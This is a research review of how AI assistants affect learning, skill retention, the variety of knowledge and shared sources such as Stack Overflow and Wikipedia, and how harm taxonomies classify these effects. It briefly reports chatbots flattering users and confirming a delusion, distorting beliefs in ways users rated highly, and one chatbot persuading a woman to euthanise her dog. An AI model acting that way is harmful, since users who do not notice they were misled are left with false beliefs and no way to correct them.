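Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete code. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterward. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance. Those questions are the closest any of these trials comes to testing people's ability to check. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI had run into more errors and learned by fixing them.

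Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran two trials with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used AI solved fewer of these problems than those who had worked alone, and in two of the three trials they also skipped significantly more. Wrong answers from the assistant are unlikely to explain the results of the fraction trials, because the researchers had given it the correct solution to every problem.

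Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI improved students' learning. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI did better on tests taken without it, both afterwards and a week later. The essays they wrote without AI in the second week were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

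*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews two earlier trials with larger samples or longer gaps before testing. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied high school mathematics students, and André Barcaui gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot.

| Trial | People analysed | Effect of AI on the unaided score | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|
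| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 | −0.74 standard deviations | Same session |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first trial | 305 | −0.45 (57% solved, against 74%) | At once |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second trial | 585 | −0.20 (71% against 77%) | At once |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | −0.42 (76% against 89%) | At once |
| Contractor and Reyes, new topic | 211 | +0.28, then +0.21 | At once, then a week later |
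| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | About 1,000 | 17% lower | Later exam |
| Barcaui, coursework | 120 | 11 percentage points lower | 45 days later |

The first fractions trial probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Exclusions reduced the group without AI from 163 to 120 people, and the AI group only from 191 to 185. In the second trial, they screened everyone with a test before the AI was available, and the effect was less than half as large.

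The results may conflict because participants had different incentives. Liu and colleagues told people that their pay did not depend on correct answers. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked people to finish as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes told students that their pay depended on their performance, and students with and without AI spent about the same time learning. People may use a chatbot to avoid work when they want to finish and as a tutor when they want to learn, and homework probably involves plenty of both kinds of use.

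How people used the AI also suggests that relying on it for answers weakens understanding. In the second fractions trial, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People who had the assistant but ignored it did best, solving 89%. They may already have been more able or more determined, although the groups had scored about the same on the first test. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, students who had AI do the writing submitted better essays at first but had no advantage a week later.

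Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning some pupils to a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions. These pupils improved more during practice than pupils with the ordinary version and showed no detectable loss on the exam. Fan notes that this suggests, but doesn't establish, that a tool's design can reduce the harm.

These trials show that using AI can leave people less able to do a task alone shortly afterward. They provide much weaker evidence on whether people lose skills they already have. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) outlines a study that could test this. Researchers would give randomly chosen teams an AI checker, plant errors in their regular work, and later remove the checker to see how many errors each team could still find.

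### What happened to mathematics homework

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in ordinary schoolwork, using ten years of records from the online mathematics platform ALEKS. The records cover 3.2 million attempts to learn a topic. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but this is much harder with a problem that requires them to read and move parts of a graph on the screen. If chatbots changed how students work, their work on the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

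By 2025, the time college students spent on word problems had fallen 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On a related placement test, students sped up only when unsupervised.

The researchers then looked at questions that the platform had randomly assigned on that test. When students took the test under supervision, their odds of getting word problems right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have got 60% right would now get about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, so the same student would get about 74%. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised results would have thought students were improving.

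The opposite results are hard to explain without AI, but the researchers did not observe anyone using it. They also cannot link a student's shortcuts to that student's later mistakes, because the learning times and the test results come from different groups of people. The estimate for supervised tests is based on only 6,698 answers, and the data are compatible with a 2% to 44% fall in the odds. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

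### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how people use a chatbot outside experiments. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The team used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and rated each risk from none to severe. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message the chatbot had written.

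| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgments | The user says she trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of her life | 0.018% of conversations |

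The most common severe risks were to beliefs, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe risk across all three categories was around 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in those about software development. The cases involving beliefs more often came from sycophancy, or from precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely, than from invented facts, which were rare.

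In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which often included regret. Users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain, so user ratings are a poor way to detect this harm.

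A log of a single conversation can't show whether the user believed what she typed, whether she believed it before or a week later, or what she would have concluded without the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of distortions that had taken place are probably too low, because a user who regrets something later may never return to say so. But classification errors could make the counts too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as a severe distortion of beliefs, about 750 of the roughly 1,100 cases it flagged in this sample would be false.

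The study also provides little evidence about people who stop checking accurate answers. It excluded purely technical conversations, and a student who copied correct algebra solutions would not count as having a distorted view. Fan points out more generally that usage logs record what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it.

### Calculators and search engines

People had similar worries about calculators, but Rismanchian and colleagues argue that calculators and search engines saved time without the loss of knowledge they found after ChatGPT arrived. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and whether the result makes sense, while one who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot can skip both steps. The distinction is reasonable, but they give no comparable data on students' knowledge when the earlier tools arrived.

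Search engines are a closer comparison. They return a list of documents for the user to choose from, so she may notice that they disagree. But many people open only the first result, and a chatbot can also give links or describe both sides of a dispute. The tools differ mainly in how much work they leave to the user by default.

People can lose some skills without much harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, which they do not count as a loss of power over one's life. They would count the loss of a skill that someone needs to see the world accurately. Checking claims is such a skill, unless something else checks them at least as well.

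### Relying on experts

People have always believed things they could not check. Patients, for example, take a doctor's word for a diagnosis without evaluating the evidence, and few people think they should have to evaluate it. Trusting a reliable chatbot can be seen as the same kind of reliance.

People trust a thermometer because it has a good record, and a user has the same reason to trust a chatbot that has a good record on a certain kind of question. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argue that a language model can't deserve trust because, unlike a doctor, it can't form beliefs and revise them. That isn't convincing, because a thermometer has no beliefs either.

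Patients can trust doctors partly because doctors go through long training and other doctors can spot their mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also mention the ethical rules that limit what doctors may do with that trust. Most patients never need to check a diagnosis, but somebody has to be able to. Losing the ability to check AI answers therefore matters most among people whose job is to supervise AI, and among the students and junior staff who will do that job later.

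The evidence on such people is limited. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and then worked without it. The senior lawyers' unaided work improved, but the junior lawyers' did not.

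## How shared knowledge becomes narrower and less well maintained

A group can know less even though every member gets better answers. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because the mistakes mostly cancel out. If they all instead use the answer from the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, each person is right more often. But they now all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 90% of the time.

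The example exaggerates the loss from homogenisation, since people who read the same newspapers never make fully independent mistakes.

Shared knowledge can also deteriorate if people stop visiting and contributing to sources such as Wikipedia. Chatbots are trained on these sources too, so their good answers may depend on work that fewer people will do in the future.

### Better stories, less variety

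In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an online experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off using the AI while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

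Other researchers have found the same pattern in essays and brainstorming. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays written by people added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as essays written by GPT-4. Because GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, the comparison probably overstates the effect of using a chatbot for part of an essay. Still, in an experiment by Padmakumar and He, summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), argumentative essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model.

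Similar stories don't misinform anyone, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) accepts that homogenised output is not a problem in itself. Variety matters for knowledge when people can use it, such as when scientists test different hypotheses or a second opinion might expose a mistake in the first.

### Do different models give the same answers?

If chatbots from different companies gave different answers, people could regain some variety by using several of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as a request for a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models.

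The researchers compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Texts with a similarity near 1 mean almost the same thing, and unrelated texts score near 0. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising for models from one company.

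Randomly paired answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. This is a weak comparison, because two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues call it only a reference for the scale.

For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. They found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also had similarity scores above 0.8, so a high score doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But some of the effect remained, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

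Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues put a similar request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river and the rest used many other images. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river's share was 90.2%. The answers still varied very little, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

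Neither team asked people for metaphors, so nobody knows how many people would also have said "river". These figures show that models repeat themselves a lot, but not that they do so more than people would. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. This helps users who want variety and know how to ask for it, but most people who ask for a metaphor need only one and can't see that thousands of others received the same one.

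### Counting the claims in an answer

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims, which is closer to what matters for knowledge. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, in four steps:

1. They put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to each model.
2. A language model split the answers into about 70 million individual claims.
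3. Software grouped together claims that implied each other, so that two wordings of one fact counted once.
4. They calculated the effective number of claims on each topic, a measure ecologists use for the variety of species.

The effective number of claims is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of each distinct claim. If four claims appear equally often in a model's output, the effective number is 4. If one claim accounts for 85% of the output and the other three for 5% each, the number falls to 1.8, which reflects that someone who reads a few answers will mostly meet the same claim.

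The models' answers generally became more varied between late 2022 and 2025. GPT-5's were the most varied, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic, but the top 40 pages of a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. (*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release, says that GPT-5's information is at least 18.7% less varied than Google's, but the averages imply about 16% less.) Models gave more varied answers when they could consult search results than when they relied on memory. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

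Few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask a chatbot the same question in 200 ways, so the figures describe what a whole population might come across, not what one person learns. Someone who used to open only the first search result may now see more claims in a single chatbot answer. More variety is not always better, since a false claim raises the count as much as a neglected fact does. Wright and colleagues say that variety should be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

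This study is better evidence of homogenisation than the metaphors because it compares models with something people used before. But the gap for the best model was modest and shrinking.

### Fewer visits and fewer contributors

Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where the answers could also help others who later had the same problem. A chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked. The table shows what has happened to several shared sources.

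| What fell | By how much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on Stack Overflow | 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release | Russian and Chinese counterparts, and mathematics forums |
| Newcomers still active after a year, on the Stack Exchange sites where AI answers best | Close to half | Before ChatGPT |
| Human page views on Wikipedia, 2025 | About 8% | The same months of 2024 |
| Google searches that led to a click on an ordinary result, March 2025 | To 8%, from 15% | Searches without an AI summary |

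The Stack Overflow study, which Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues published in 2024, provides the best evidence for a causal claim. It compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese forums, because ChatGPT was hard to use in those countries, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then weak at mathematics. These forums show roughly what would have happened without ChatGPT, since a general decline in online forums would have affected them too.

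Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the ratings users gave the remaining posts. If the lost posts had been mostly repetitive questions that nobody needed, the average rating should have risen. Experienced and inexperienced users also cut back by similar amounts. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a comparable study of Wikipedia by Lyu and colleagues, in which people read and wrote less in the areas where ChatGPT was a good substitute. Comparing topics gives fairly good evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the decline, because most other causes would affect all topics.

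The newcomers matter because they include future experts. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a 2026 study of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, in which Junlei Du and colleagues found that committed regulars had barely changed their behaviour. This differs from the Stack Overflow result, perhaps because the two teams studied different sites and measured different things. If newcomers no longer become regulars, a site could look healthy for years and then have nobody to replace the regulars who leave.

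Wikipedia's own figure for its decline in readers is much weaker evidence about AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, announced the figure in October 2025 after improving its methods for distinguishing people from bots. It blamed the decline on both generative AI and social media, and a comparison with the previous year can't separate their effects. The foundation worries that fewer readers will mean fewer volunteers and donors.

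The Pew Research Center's data on clicks come from the browsing records of 900 American adults, who clicked a link inside the AI summary in only 1% of visits to search pages that had one. But Google shows summaries more often for longer searches and full questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. To measure how much the summaries themselves affect clicks, researchers would have to show them to some users and hide them from others at random.

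When a reader learns the same thing from an accurate AI summary as from the source itself, the lost visit does harm only if the source then gets worse. The evidence that sources get worse is weaker than the evidence that people use them less.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks whether people would notice that they were losing rare knowledge and go back to the fuller sources. By "knowledge collapse" he means a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, along with a narrowing of what they think is worth looking for. His simulation works like this:

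1. The truth about a subject is a bell-shaped curve. Common views lie near the centre and rare ones in the tails.
2. In each round, 25 people decide how to learn. They can draw on the whole curve at full price, use a cheaper AI source that leaves out the tails, or learn nothing.
3. The public's picture of the subject is a smoothed curve through the last 100 things anyone learned.
4. People earn more if what they learn moves this picture closer to the truth. They see how much each source has paid in the past and adjust their choices.
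5. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives. It takes the existing public picture to be the full range of knowledge and searches only within it.

Step 4 gives people a reason to save neglected knowledge. If everyone uses the AI source, that knowledge becomes scarce, and anyone who pays for the full source can earn more by supplying it.

Peterson measures the error in the public's picture with a number called the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. After nine generations the distance was 0.09 when the AI source cost as much as the full one. It was 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price. (Peterson describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth, but these distances imply about 4.4 times.)

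The damage is smaller when people learn faster how much the full source is worth, because they return to it sooner, and when the discount on the AI source is smaller, because fewer people switch to it. An AI source that leaves out only very rare views does little harm. Without new generations, the public loses sight of some rare views, but the loss doesn't keep growing. The collapse therefore depends on new generations mistaking the views they inherit for the full range.

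The standard version of the model assumes a very narrow AI source, which omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, or over 40% of the curve. Wright and colleagues' results suggest that recent AI models are not nearly so narrow compared with a web search, although the two measures are not equivalent. The discount is probably too small, because reading a chatbot's summary takes perhaps a hundredth of the time it takes to read a book. The model is useful for showing which conditions matter, but the distances it produces are not forecasts.

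### A model in which accurate AI does the harm

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe a different route to collapse, in which AI answers are accurate and people respond sensibly to them. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how bonds differ from shares, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as when an investor will need her money. An investor needs both kinds and acquires both when she studies investment. Some of what she learns adds to the general knowledge that other people can use.

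If an AI agent can tell an investor which investment suits her, she has less reason to study investing. Her own decision may well improve, but she contributes less to shared knowledge. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so it declines unless people keep adding to it. That decline makes studying less rewarding, so people study even less.

This can produce a tipping point. Suppose a forum has 1,250 current answers. Each year 20% of them go out of date and members write 250 new ones, so the number stays steady. If it ever falls below 800, people find the forum less useful and write only 100 a year.

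A slightly larger drop in contributions can leave the forum with far fewer answers. If chatbots reduce contributions by 30%, members write 175 answers a year and the forum settles at 875. If chatbots reduce contributions by 40%, members write 150 a year, enough to sustain only 750. Once the forum drops below 800, after about eleven years, contributions fall again to 60 a year and the forum shrinks towards 300.

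In the full model, general knowledge can disappear. Personal advice then becomes almost useless, because nobody has the background knowledge to apply it. The risk grows as AI becomes more accurate, whereas in Peterson's model it shrinks if the AI source covers more of the curve.

| | Peterson | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What AI offers | Cheap answers that omit rare views | Accurate advice for one person's situation |
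| Why knowledge declines | People stop seeking rare views and forget that they exist | People study less and so contribute less |
| Would better AI help? | Yes, if it covered more rare views | No, if it only gave more accurate personal advice |
| What prevents collapse | A small discount, quick recognition of what the full source is worth, no new generations with a narrower outlook | Learning that people keep up anyway, better ways to pool what they learn, limits on AI's accuracy |

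The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model by the MIT research centre that published it, gives mandatory professional training as an example of learning that people keep up anyway. Public forums and open repositories help pool knowledge. A more drastic proposal would impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents, so that public knowledge could recover, and then permanently cap the accuracy of their advice.

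This would make people's decisions worse now to prevent a collapse that may never happen. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the collapse occurs only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. The invented forum survives a 30% reduction but fails after a 40% one, so the outcome depends heavily on how strongly people respond, which the model doesn't estimate from data.

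In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects to another of the model's assumptions, that each generation consists of identical people who make a single choice about effort and never overlap with the next generation. Real communities include people who like to learn and teach regardless of what AI can do, and older members who pass on what they know. Her objection fits the Stack Exchange regulars who barely changed their behaviour, but not the missing newcomers.

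The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar let AI generate some knowledge, the worst outcome was a low level of general knowledge instead of none. This version is more realistic for mathematics, where AI systems already write original proofs. It is less clear whether it is more realistic for subjects that require first-hand observation, such as local politics.

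People can also protect shared knowledge by checking what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox by Collins and colleagues. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, but copied information goes stale when the world changes, so a population full of copiers ends up no better informed on average than one without any. In the simulation, this remained true when people could also copy from an AI, but not when people whose copied answer had failed could learn for themselves. Doing so requires skills that reliance on AI may weaken.

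### The "vicious cycle" in the news

On 2 October 2026, the technology site TechRadar published *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026). According to the rest of its headline, research shows that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. A Hungarian report published the same day, PCWPlus' *Idiocracy a valóságban?*, attributes a similar warning to the University of Copenhagen. The research in TechRadar's headline is therefore very probably Wright and colleagues' study of claims, which the university had publicised a week earlier.

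That study measured how varied the models' claims were and found that variety had mostly increased, which Wright and colleagues present as evidence against the gloomier accounts. It did not model collapse or observe a cycle. Wright and colleagues warn about what could happen if chatbots replace web search while remaining less varied than it, or if AI-written text fills the web pages that chatbots consult.

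The second danger would create a real cycle, in which chatbots draw on text that chatbots wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates chatbots that look up documents before answering, and finds that their answers become less varied when they wrote those documents themselves. Wright and colleagues recommend giving chatbots a diverse set of documents to consult and limiting how much of it is AI-written.

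Filtering out AI text would not be enough, however. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write her own article about the films it listed. No detector would flag the article because she wrote it herself, even though the chatbot chose the films. Journalists have long copied such lists from Google's top results, but according to *RAG Collapse*, AI makes these articles much cheaper to produce.

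### When models learn from other models

Model collapse is a related problem in AI training. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models trained indiscriminately on the output of earlier models develop irreversible defects, and that rare content disappears first. In one of their examples, which Peterson reproduces, a small language model had to continue a passage about medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation of training on its predecessors' text it was writing about jackrabbits.

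Rare content disappears partly by chance. Suppose 1% of texts mention an unusual treatment, and each new model is trained on 100 texts generated by the previous one. There is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of those texts mentions the treatment, in which case it would be missing from the training data of all later models.

The remedy is to keep the human texts in the training data. If the texts that mention the treatment stay there, no unlucky sample can remove them. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues confirmed this in 2024. Their models got steadily worse when AI-generated data replaced the old data in each generation, but did not collapse when it was added to the old data. Developers who keep their archives can therefore avoid the extreme case. Peterson, however, cites work on image models in which even small amounts of AI-made data did damage that later training on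 real images did not easily repair. Variety among the models may also help, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) concludes.

Old archives can't supply new facts. A model trained on every Stack Overflow answer up to 2022 will have no information about a software bug that appeared in 2026 unless a person or AI system investigates it and makes the result available.

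### Does AI widen access to knowledge?

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that AI agents might broaden access to specialised knowledge, which could outweigh some loss of variety. Someone who reads only a language with few books and websites may have had little variety to lose. Suppose the web pages she can read contain 300 distinct claims about a disease, and a chatbot that translates from English gives her access to 2,000. She is far better informed, even if English speakers could have found 2,500 with a search engine and her neighbours all receive the same answers.

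Wright and colleagues compared what models said about particular countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language, but had to leave out Saudi Arabia because its local-language articles contained so little. A reader who depended on those articles would probably gain a lot from a good chatbot.

A chatbot may give people an outsider's view of their own country. In five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues compared, the models' claims matched the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and the reverse was true in none. The researchers asked all their questions in English, so the results don't show what a chatbot tells someone who asks in Arabic or Hungarian. They also don't show how much more that person learns than they did before using a chatbot, which we would need to know to determine how far AI widens access.

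People can gain and lose variety in what they learn at the same time. A speaker of a small language learns more about the rest of the world, while other people, including some of her compatriots, increasingly learn about her country from English sources. If local writers lose their readers to chatbots, later models may also have less local material to train on.

Two recent papers suggest ways to keep more of the benefit of using AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that people produced a more varied set of ideas when they worked in their native languages, and that the ideas remained more varied after translation into English. It recommends using AI to refine people's ideas rather than to supply them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems trained on local or specialised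 data with a single global system. In its model, the local systems always improve learning, but replacing them with the global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

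## How risk and harm taxonomies classify these harms

People need names for the harms described so far before they can count them or hold a company responsible for preventing them. Researchers and regulators often take these names from a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of categories for sorting risks or reported harms. A harm that fits none of the categories is easy to overlook, and one that fits badly may be counted as something else.

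### What to sort by

A Colorado lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court denied the motion, and Crabill faced legal consequences. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth (2025) classify the incident by its cause, the type of harm, and who was harmed. They attribute it to a hallucination combined with improper use of the chatbot, list the harms as damage to reputation and civil rights, and identify Crabill and his client as the people affected.

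A developer who wants to prevent another such case needs to know the cause, and a court awarding compensation needs to know who was harmed. Both are fairly easy to identify here, and also in the case of the truthful but uninformative application letters. The cause in the case of the letters is thousands of separate decisions to use a chatbot, and the people harmed are employers and the able applicants they fail to hire. The type of harm is harder to classify, because few taxonomies have a category for evidence that has stopped being informative.

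A taxonomy's designer must also decide whether a case can have more than one label. Suppose 100 deepfake frauds each make people a little more suspicious of genuine video calls. If each case gets only one label, the records will list 100 cases of fraud and none of lost trust, whereas allowing two labels will add 100 cases of lost trust.

Many risks belong in several categories. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues had GPT-4o sort risks that people had already sorted by hand. One risk was that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and private data. GPT-4o put it under misinformation, whereas people had put it under discrimination. Rao and colleagues reasonably decline to call this an error.

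### The general-purpose lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that researchers have described in print, so it can include harms that nobody has yet observed. It sorts the risks by cause and by type.

The causal part records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after the system's release. The letters can easily be labeled human, unintentional and after release. An applicant who accidentally pasted a friend's medical records into a chatbot would get the same three labels.

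The other part has seven broad domains and 23 narrower categories. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines them in a version labelled provisional. Category 3.1, false or misleading information, covers systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information", which can give users inaccurate beliefs. A one-sided summary of true sentences fits this category if "deceptive" includes true statements that mislead. The hiring manager's case doesn't fit, since her beliefs are accurate.

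Category 3.2 has a much more promising title, "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", which could cover public doubt about the genuine photograph of the graves at Minab, or the loss of new answers on Stack Overflow. But its definition begins with "Highly personalized AI-generated misinformation" that creates filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs. Someone who followed that definition would probably leave out both examples.

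The definition also describes nearly the opposite of homogenisation. People in filter bubbles stop sharing a picture of the world because they each see something different, whereas under homogenisation they all see much the same thing and may share its mistakes. The repository does mention homogenisation in 6.3, on the devaluation of human effort, but only of "cultural experiences". That phrase fits the similar short stories better than it fits a narrower range of facts about a disease.

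Category 5.1 covers overreliance. Its definition mentions emotional dependence, misplaced trust in emergencies, reduced autonomy and weaker social ties, but not forgetting how to check a claim. Category 5.2, loss of human agency, is closer because it includes the risk that people may become "cognitively enfeebled". However, it attributes this to AI systems taking over decisions, which hardly describes a student copying correct algebra answers.

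*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), a general framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones, such as a violation of privacy. It also separates harms that have happened from those that might. An employer who can no longer learn anything from letters has suffered an intangible harm. If she then hires the wrong person and loses money, she has suffered a tangible one too. The distinction helps in deciding what evidence to look for, but it doesn't describe what happened to anyone's knowledge.

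AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems, lists the loss of creativity and critical thinking among its societal and cultural harms. This label fits the student better than either MIT category because it names the ability she is losing and applies even when no answer is wrong.

NIST AI 600-1, the 2024 guide to generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the widest category for information. Its "information integrity" category covers content that blurs fact with opinion or leaves out uncertainty, as well as content that helps disinformation campaigns. It therefore includes a summary that drops a study's caveats, even if no sentence in the summary can be proved false. NIST puts invented facts, overreliance and homogenisation under three other headings, so information integrity alone leaves out much of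 the harm.

### What 499 incidents contained

A category is of little practical use if nobody ever applies it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, tested this on 499 publicly reported incidents. (They are a different group from the Li, Yi and Chen who described the accuracy paradox.)

The researchers took incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and kept only those in which a generative system was at fault. They started with categories from earlier taxonomies and revised them as they read the cases. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, classified the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. They could assign each incident any number of causes but at most two harms. If there were more, they chose the two most severe, judging by who was harmed and how badly.

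The result was a list of 41 harms in 12 categories. The table shows how often each category came up and lists its most common harms.

| Category | Times used | Most common harms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation (108), loss of rights over one's work or likeness (69) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | False beliefs (68), pollution of the information ecosystem (10), erosion of trust in public information (6) |
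| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdened ecosystems (26), breach of norms (25), loss of creativity or critical thinking (19) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58), defamation (22) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Financial loss (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Exclusion (11), cyberattacks (11) |
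| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution (1), energy use (1) |

Epistemic harms are fairly common in this table, but most of them involve somebody believing something false. Pollution of the information ecosystem and erosion of trust together appear only 16 times, and overreliance appears only once. The 19 cases of lost creativity or critical thinking are hard to interpret because the category covers both artists whose work is replaced by a machine and students who stop reasoning.

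The two-harm limit may have hidden some epistemic harms, but it can't be the whole explanation. The categories add up to 802 labels. If every incident got at least one label, 303 got two and 196 got only one. The researchers could have given those 196 a second label but saw no second harm to record.

A more important reason is that Li and colleagues deliberately left out long-term effects, because the technology was changing so fast. When a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst. For example, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they treated the decision as a mistake that had harmed her badly. They did not, however, speculate about what many such events might add up to over the years. This rule is sensible for classifying news reports, but it means we can learn almost nothing from the single case of overreliance about how common overreliance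 is.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reports are a skewed sample. Deepfake impersonations are sensational and easy to understand, so they are probably overrepresented. People who use AI at work or university without permission have a reason to hide it.

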